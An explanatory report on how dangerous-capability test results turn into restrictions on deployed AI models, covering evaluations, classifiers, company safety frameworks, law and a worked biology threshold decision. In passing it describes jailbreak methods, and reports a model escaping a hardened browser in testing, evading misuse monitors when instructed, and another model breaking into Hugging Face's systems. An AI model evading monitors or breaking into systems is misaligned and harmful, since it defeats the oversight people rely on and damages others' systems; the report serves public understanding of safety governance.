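# How dangerous-capability test results become restrictions on deployed AI models

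## What is tested before release and what can be restricted afterwards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release. Depending on the results, a company may release the model with few restrictions, block certain uses, allow those uses only for vetted customers, or keep the model to itself.

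Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model, so a score for the underlying capability of one applies to both. They differ in how much of that capability users can access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards (measures that make misuse of a deployed model harder), while organisations with a beneficial purpose in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

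### The tests

The quickest tests are question sets, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which has multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the September predecessor of the current model, reports a score of 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for the human experts who set the baseline. (A system card is a document that a developer publishes about one model's tests and safeguards.) However, answering questions about viruses is a small part of making one. More generally, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that automated tests run quickly but often give an incomplete picture of what a model can do.

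Agent tasks come closer to real work. The tester gives the model tools and a goal, then grades what it produces over many steps. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long tasks about designing a complete process for acquiring a pathogen. Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes ExploitBench, in which a model writes working attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra also did well on that version, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

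Automatic grading can also be unreliable. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model has to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening that gene-synthesis companies run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic plans to retire the test because the grader can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would never yield a functioning virus.

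In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and then judge what it gives them. Anthropic's reviewers score that help from 0 to 4. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. With panels this small, the results depend a good deal on which experts take part.

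Uplift trials test most directly for harm by measuring how much more a person can achieve with the model than with the other tools available to them. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, novices work through a simulated sequence of steps from a weapons scenario, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates. These trials are slow, and Anthropic sometimes skips them for models that do not advance the state of the art.

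There are less expensive substitutes for a trial with a comparison group. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams of specialists had 16 hours to solve a hard research problem using the current model, Mythos 5.2. Of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility. The time savings are also people's guesses about what would have happened without the model, which are weaker evidence than a comparison group would provide.

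Developers run most of these tests themselves, with some outside help. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on AI research tasks with checkable answers. It had access to the model and used a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the evaluation before METR approved it.

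In nearly every form of test, a model that refuses to answer gets the same zero score as one that doesn't know the answer. To tell the two apart, developers test a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse. This version also approximates the worst case, because someone who gets past the released product's safeguards would be using roughly the same model. Anthropic took several of its biology results for Mythos 5.1 from a helpful-only version for this reason. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, but Anthropic thinks this happened too rarely to change its conclusions.

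### From a score to a risk

A dangerous-capability test score measures what a model can do, but whether the model causes harm also depends on who uses it, what safeguards are in place, and what that person could have used instead.

The Mythos 5.1 red teaming shows that how dangerous a model is depends on who uses it. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and gave yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch these mistakes, while others carried them forward. Anthropic also gave a group of its science fellows instructions similar to the experts'. Reviewers found the fellows' plans only marginally feasible, while the experts rated most of their own scenarios as feasible. A single capability score cannot reflect this difference between users.

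It is harder to establish what else a person could use, because someone has to choose the comparison. METR's review *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's standard for biology, under which help to novices counts if it goes meaningfully beyond the tools available in 2021. That standard is demanding for a developer. If the comparison were with rival chatbots, each new model could look harmless simply because the last one was just as helpful. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it likewise aimed its protections at help "additive to what is already possible without large language models". The protections were not meant to cover the chemical formula of sarin, for example, because anyone can look it up.

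Developers mostly leave dangerous abilities in the model and control who can use them. Deleting the underlying knowledge would make many of these controls unnecessary, but a lot of it is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. The biology that helps with a vaccine can help someone modify a pathogen, and defenders look for flaws in a program in much the same way as attackers. In its overview of safeguards, the Frontier Model Forum concludes that removing all such material from the training data would badly damage a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Methods for removing knowledge after training remain unproven, and a little further training can sometimes undo them.

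### The controls

They have seven main ways of doing so:

- Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline certain requests.
- Classifiers are automated systems that read requests, responses or both and decide whether they fall in a blocked category.
- Fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.
- Access rules open some blocked uses to people and organisations that the developer has checked.
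- Monitoring looks for misuse in the traffic, either live or offline, which means in stored or sampled traffic after the response has gone out.
- Account bans shut out users whom the developer catches misusing the model.
- Holding a model back keeps it from everyone, or from all but a few organisations, until the developer thinks the other controls are good enough.

Developers combine these controls because each one can fail. Refusal training changes how a model behaves without removing the underlying knowledge, and people find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. Rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps may be enough. Anthropic's 2025 protections focused on universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole class of harmful tasks, because a weapons project needs a long series of answers and a single one would not help an attacker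 much.

A false positive is a permitted request that a classifier flags, and a false negative is a prohibited request that it misses. Recall is the share of prohibited requests that it flags. Suppose that a million requests include 100 prohibited ones, and that a classifier flags 90 of those along with 10,000 permitted requests. Its recall is 90%, and it flags only about 1% of permitted requests. Yet more than 99% of the requests it flags are permitted, because prohibited requests are so rare.

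Some of that interruption is deliberate. Developers block some probably harmless requests, known as a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic widened the margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable. Anthropic counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the classifier was never supposed to block it, so the published false-positive rate can be low even when a fair amount of legitimate work is blocked.

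To judge any claim about a safeguard, readers also need to know its scope (the uses the developer wants it to block) and its coverage (the share of traffic it runs on). Even a classifier with excellent recall can't detect harmful use in traffic it doesn't check.

### The chain in order

The process that turns test results into restrictions has seven stages: a test result, a threshold decision, a list of blocked uses, enforcement, testing of the safeguards, monitoring after release, and revision. The Frontier Model Forum describes the core of this process as two assessments. Developers first assess whether the model has a dangerous ability and, if it does, whether the remaining risk after safeguards is acceptable.

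GPT-6 Astra went through most of the stages in a few weeks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert views, it could no longer rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities. Critical is a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability, described in advance, at which a developer's framework calls for stronger protections. OpenAI kept testing the model. In expert-led trials, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

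Because of that, the safeguards had to stop attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on well-protected targets. OpenAI combined refusal training with classifiers, including probes, which are small classifiers that take little compute to run and use a model's internal activations instead of its text. It applied stricter refusals to accounts that looked risky. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with wider access for defenders to follow.

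OpenAI then tested the safeguards. On its set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also reran old jailbreaks and used automated attackers to look for new ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release on 3 September, describes monitoring for misuse by people and for unauthorised actions by the model whenever it uses tools. It also reports that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers told it to try.

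Revising safeguards usually takes longer. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and said it would keep adjusting them. Anthropic had already adjusted Claude Fable 5's safeguards after the model's June 2026 release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

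Restrictions can rest on caution as much as on a measured result. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, so it assumes that it could and applies the protections. It decided that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but still restricted dual-use research biology.

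### How the practice began

In 2023 METR proposed written policies linking tests to protections, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which it says it wrote well before models came near the abilities it covers. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one.

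Anthropic released every model under its baseline safety standard until May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a higher standard designed to guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not yet established that the model needed this protection. Anthropic wanted to practise using the new classifiers and security measures before they became necessary, and reserved the right to loosen them if further tests showed they weren't needed.

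Anthropic judged its first Mythos-class model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and limited it to a handful of organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months later, on 9 June 2026, the company released Fable 5 to the public, with blocks on hacking infrastructure and on sensitive biology.

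## What company frameworks and laws require when a threshold is crossed

Most of the rules that connect a test result to a restriction come from the developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework that sets capability thresholds and the protections required when a model crosses them. These frameworks are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to manage or disclose the risks from dangerous capabilities, but both leave most of the detail to the developers.

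### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets four thresholds. A model crosses the known-weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The novel-weapons threshold covers work for which a well-funded team would otherwise need a world-leading specialist. The other two cover AI systems that hold sensitive positions and could commit sabotage, and AI that could automate research. None of the four covers cyberattacks, so the cybersecurity blocks on Fable do not result from any threshold in the policy.

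For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, it plans to maintain or improve the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4, known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, red teaming, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic may change the details as long as the protection stays equally strong. Outsiders could in principle check this promise, unlike most in these frameworks, by testing whether a new classifier is weaker than the old one.

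Anthropic's plan for novel weapons is vaguer. It will extend protections of at least the same strength to more uses, "covering the most likely vectors", without listing them. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which a developer should be able to argue that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen copy. That would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard on its own.

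A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation plausibly explained much of the increase. Its plan for this threshold includes logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for problems, and publishing a risk report that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

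Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so the two officials have wide discretion.

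### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical.

In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit useful flaws. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level.

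A High model needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI deploys it, except in the self-improvement category, where it needs only security controls. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. At both levels, the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI can argue that they do so because the model resists jailbreaks, because monitoring would catch misuse in time, or because only trustworthy people have access. For each deployment, OpenAI identifies how to measure each safeguard and how effective it must be. The safeguards in the framework are examples, and OpenAI warns against reading them as a checklist.

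*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises that version for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. Its main criticism is that the safeguard sections mostly do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right for High models, because OpenAI promises to minimise risk sufficiently but also decides what is sufficient, which makes the promise hard to break.

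At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team behind this process in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

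OpenAI's rule for Critical models is the strictest in the three frameworks. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold, but Astra reached it before the update.

OpenAI then slowed its training but did not stop all of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI slowed down partly because of Astra and partly because another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems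 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold.

Whether this complied with the halt rule depends on when OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards, and OpenAI is the judge of that. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, including use inside the company. If an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. OpenAI worked out many of these new controls under pressure, with the model already in training, and it had no published Critical standard to compare them with.

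On 18 August OpenAI promised to revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for doing this. It does not appear to have published a successor to the April 2025 framework it had promised to revise.

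### Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026), from its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has main thresholds called critical capability levels. A model that reaches one could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it had no safeguards. The April version added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe" numerically.

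Google sets critical levels for misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the weapons category also has a tracked level. A third critical level for misuse, which Google calls exploratory, covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI, by contrast, moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025. Google also has levels for automated AI research and for models that might evade oversight. It sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, in case a model crosses a critical level before the next full assessment.

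When a model reaches a misuse level, Google develops safeguards, tests them, and estimates the remaining risk. The safeguards may include refusal training, monitoring, user verification and bug bounties, but none is compulsory. At a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is now acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" must agree before an external release, but Google does not say who performs this function. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

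These safeguards against misuse apply only to external releases. Google can keep developing a model that has reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and let employees use it, without applying them. It still has to protect the model from theft, but it can use less than the recommended security if comparable models are no better protected. OpenAI's Critical threshold is stricter as written because it applies before anyone outside the company has access.

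| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation; a tracked level for weapons |
| Most specific requirement | Classifiers at least as robust as its first ones | No further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards | A safety case before external release at a critical level |
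| Standard for going ahead | Benefits justify the risks | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Remaining risk is "acceptable" |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | An unnamed "governance function" |

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

All three companies allow for the argument that a restriction achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. OpenAI sets the clearest conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information supporting that claim.

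The condition about staying more protective would prevent two companies that both followed it from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards. But a single careless developer could still lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. OpenAI would also be judging the effect on overall risk when it had a commercial reason to find that effect small.

Google counts other companies' models among the ordinary factors in its risk assessment. If a public model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google considers its own release likely to add little risk. It does not promise to announce when this reasoning has affected a decision. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed. When Anthropic relies on the comparison because risk across the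 industry is high, the report must explain how the comparison affected its assessment. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other models.

### The dispute over pausing alone

Competition also led Anthropic to give up its best-known commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't build adequate protections, it would have to stop, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this unconditional promise.

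Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Without clear evidence, Anthropic found it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

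Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the requirements for much more capable models. RAND says the highest level on its security scale, which would stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its own higher levels so they would be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

Anthropic's central argument is that if only one company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It admits that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

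Critics see the change as a broken promise. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners, and that the organisers cited the February decision.

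Anthropic's account of the old policy partly supports the critics. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better safeguards, because employees had to treat them as requirements for launching a model. The new policy relies partly on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that are explicitly not hard commitments. Anthropic says it will grade its progress and try not to weaken goals just because it has missed them. That creates some pressure to meet the goals, but missing one doesn't stop a release.

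Still, a promise to stop means little if the company would abandon it once stopping became expensive, and Anthropic may have been right to say so in advance. The change matters more for future models than for current ones, since the ASL-3 protections against known weapons remain in the policy.

Anthropic still promises to delay developing or deploying models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but only in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against careless competitors, the situation that worries Anthropic most. Version 3.1 of its framework, in April, made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause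 in other cases. OpenAI's slowdown in August suggests that a leading developer can do so without waiting for its rivals, at least for a few weeks.

### Rewording the thresholds

Companies can also change what a threshold means. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel weapons in version 3.3 of its framework on 26 May, according to its list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold previously covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team make such weapons. To meet it now, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier.

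In Anthropic's explanation of the new terms, the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The specialist whom the model replaces would be one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, and the weapon would have to be capable of at least as much damage as COVID-19. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and it is fixed, like the 2021 baseline OpenAI uses for biology.

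The new threshold is probably higher. Many people would call it significant help if a model only saved an expert time, which earns a 2 out of 4 in Anthropic's expert red teaming. Substituting for a world-leading specialist sounds much more like a 4. Anthropic said it made the change because the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. There is a case for that, because a good research assistant speeds up most kinds of biology, so the old wording could have covered models that don't make the hardest step in creating a new weapon any easier.

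The practical effect may be small so far, because Anthropic restricted dual-use research biology on Mythos 5.1 even though it judged that the model fell short of the threshold. But that restriction is now a voluntary precaution, so it would be easier to withdraw than one the policy required.

Other revisions followed a similar pattern. In May 2025, the month it first applied its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to stop. It argued that attackers were more likely to get dangerous biology help through a universal jailbreak than by stealing the model. In July 2026 it clarified that a model can meet the acceleration part of the research threshold only if AI progress actually speeds up. AI tools that merely offset a slowdown from other causes do not meet it, however much work they do. Five months earlier, Anthropic had written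 that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold.

Each of these changes has a reasonable explanation, and Anthropic published all of them. But a company close to a threshold has an interest in where it is set. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board can approve them after consulting the Trust, without needing outside agreement.

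### What the law adds

The EU AI Act goes furthest in requiring controls. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not specify a classifier or refusal rate.

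Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it must define in advance which risks they consider acceptable, apply suitable safeguards, and proceed only if they judge that a model meets their criteria. Companies' own voluntary frameworks are similar, but a regulator can now challenge the company's judgment. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

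California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risks and apply safeguards. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The Act does not specify where to set a threshold or what to block, but it requires developers to follow their published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

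It therefore matters which document counts as the legal framework. Anthropic meets these duties through separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) took a similar approach in May, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and European rules. That document covers safeguards, security, incident reporting and the procedure for changing the framework itself. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of OpenAI's approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. California may therefore be unable to enforce the most demanding promises in the voluntary documents, such as OpenAI's halt rule.

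The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary too. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, it is unclear what the auditors will check or whether a company will have to restrict a model that crosses one of its own thresholds.

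## How test scores become a threshold decision

A framework ties protections to thresholds, but someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed one. The biological assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026, is a useful example because it gives the result of each test and the reasons for the conclusion.

CB-1, Anthropic's known-weapons threshold, is about helping people with basic technical training. CB-2, its novel-weapons threshold, is about replacing rare specialists. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed only CB-1, but still restricted dual-use research biology.

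### The biology results

Anthropic ran automated tests for each threshold, and also had people work with the model in two kinds of exercise.

| Test | Threshold | Benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 0.221, the human experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA-screening test | CB-1 | All 10 pathogens, for "low concern" | 1 of 10 |
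| RNA prediction and design | CB-2 | Better than 75% of human participants; then better than the best one | Passed the first |
| Gene-therapy virus prediction | CB-2 | Better than a standard protein model | Passed |
| Biology expert red teaming | Both | No pass mark; 4 means a world-leading expert | Median of 2 |
| Tabletop exercise | Both | No pass mark | Generalists nearly matched specialists |

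Mythos 5.1 reached every CB-1 benchmark except the one for DNA screening, the test Anthropic plans to retire because it doubts the grading. Even the lower of that test's two levels of concern requires success with all ten pathogens by at least one method.

The virology questions have a different weakness. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59, so both had also beaten the human experts by a wide margin. The order of the models is uncertain, because before Anthropic's recent update to the test software, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Anthropic does not consider differences of this size meaningful. Researchers call a test saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer shows improvement. The virology questions still leave room for higher scores, but Anthropic learns little from seeing another model beat the experts.

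Saturation can also lead a developer to discount a worrying score. In a simulated influence campaign, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its harmful manipulation threshold. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons to distrust the score, but they leave the developer relying on its own judgment about a model that is now capable enough for the answer to matter.

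The two automated tests for CB-2 came from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, and used unpublished data, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. In the RNA test, Anthropic compared the model with 57 people whom Dyno had tested since 2018, from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 outperformed 75% of them at design and 90% at prediction. One of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best human score. In the gene-therapy test, the model used only its own knowledge and still predicted more accurately than the standard software. Anthropic describes both skills as necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences. Good scores therefore could not show that the model was able to design them, though poor scores would have been reassuring.

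The RNA test may even underestimate the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the people had two to ten times as many resources as the model. The people had two to three hours, and the critique puts the cost of a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. The model had two hours and a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), which cost about $50. Models often do better on hard problems when they can use more computation. Anthropic also ran a version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. That fits the criticism, but the old reports may have helped more than the extra time did.

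The tabletop exercise addressed CB-2 more directly, by testing whether generalists with the model could match specialists. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had a plant-disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

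Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. This appears to be the strongest evidence that the model was approaching CB-2, but that threshold concerns a small number of world-leading specialists, who are much harder to find than plant pathologists with doctorates. Specialists also noticed technical problems that the model had missed. With only five teams, one unusually good generalist could have changed the result.

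In the expert red teaming, nobody rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to a world-leading expert. Biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 thought Mythos 5.1 was no better, and some thought it was worse. The chemists disagreed more, with ratings that amounted to 3, 3 and 0. The median of these is 3 and the average is 2, so choosing one over the other changes the model's overall rating by a full level.

### How Anthropic reached its conclusions

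For CB-1, Anthropic relied mostly on its earlier decisions. It had already treated less capable models as having crossed the threshold, so it treated Mythos 5.1 the same way and kept the same kinds of protection. Anthropic explains that once the protections for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed it. This saves effort, but it also meant the September tests had little influence on the outcome, because it is hard to imagine a score on any one of them that would have led Anthropic to remove the protections.

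For CB-2, Anthropic had to argue that the model fell short, and it based the argument on four weaknesses:

- The model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced one that reviewers considered new, and it kept returning to the same design however people prompted it.
- It accepted the user's framing of a problem, made plans that were too optimistic, and missed how errors add up over a long project.
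- It almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported what a paper had found.
- It gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were, and proposed laboratory work that ignored the limits on space and staff.

Better prompts and tools reduced some of these problems, but the model still lacked ideas and knowledge. Anthropic concluded that the model could not substitute for a scarce specialist.

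No formula connects these weaknesses to the scores in the table. The model passed the first benchmark in both automated tests for CB-2, and Anthropic then decided whether it had crossed the threshold based mainly on what people had seen while working with it. Mowshowitz calls such decisions "ultimately a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well and agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed CB-2. He wants Anthropic to explain what higher score would have triggered the threshold. That would make the decision easier to check, but a fixed score on the existing tests could easily have given the wrong answer, because a model can pass them without being able to do what CB-2 describes.

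Red teamers used an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than the finished model's. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, so it kept its conclusion with slightly less confidence. Any bias from this difference would have made the finished model look further from CB-2 than it was.

Anthropic first applied the wider biology restrictions to Mythos 5 in June. It said then that its decision on CB-2 was "much less clear" than for previous models, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Two weeks before the release, Anthropic had dropped the old wording of CB-2, under which a model only had to "significantly help" a capable team. By Anthropic's description, Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the old threshold. The rewording therefore seems to have changed whether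 the model formally crossed CB-2, though Anthropic restricted it anyway.

Since then, Anthropic has applied similar safeguards to models that perform similarly. Opus 5 was weaker, so it did not get the wider restrictions. Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, performed much like Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses, so Anthropic gave it the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1.

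In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. In one of its exercise's two scenarios, on rare-earth elements, 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Anthropic still found that the model often made errors of judgment, such as overestimating how new a small variation on existing work was. Mowshowitz worries that, with each model only modestly better than the last, a model or someone using it will eventually overcome the remaining weaknesses. He doubts that this method will detect the change in advance.

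### Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

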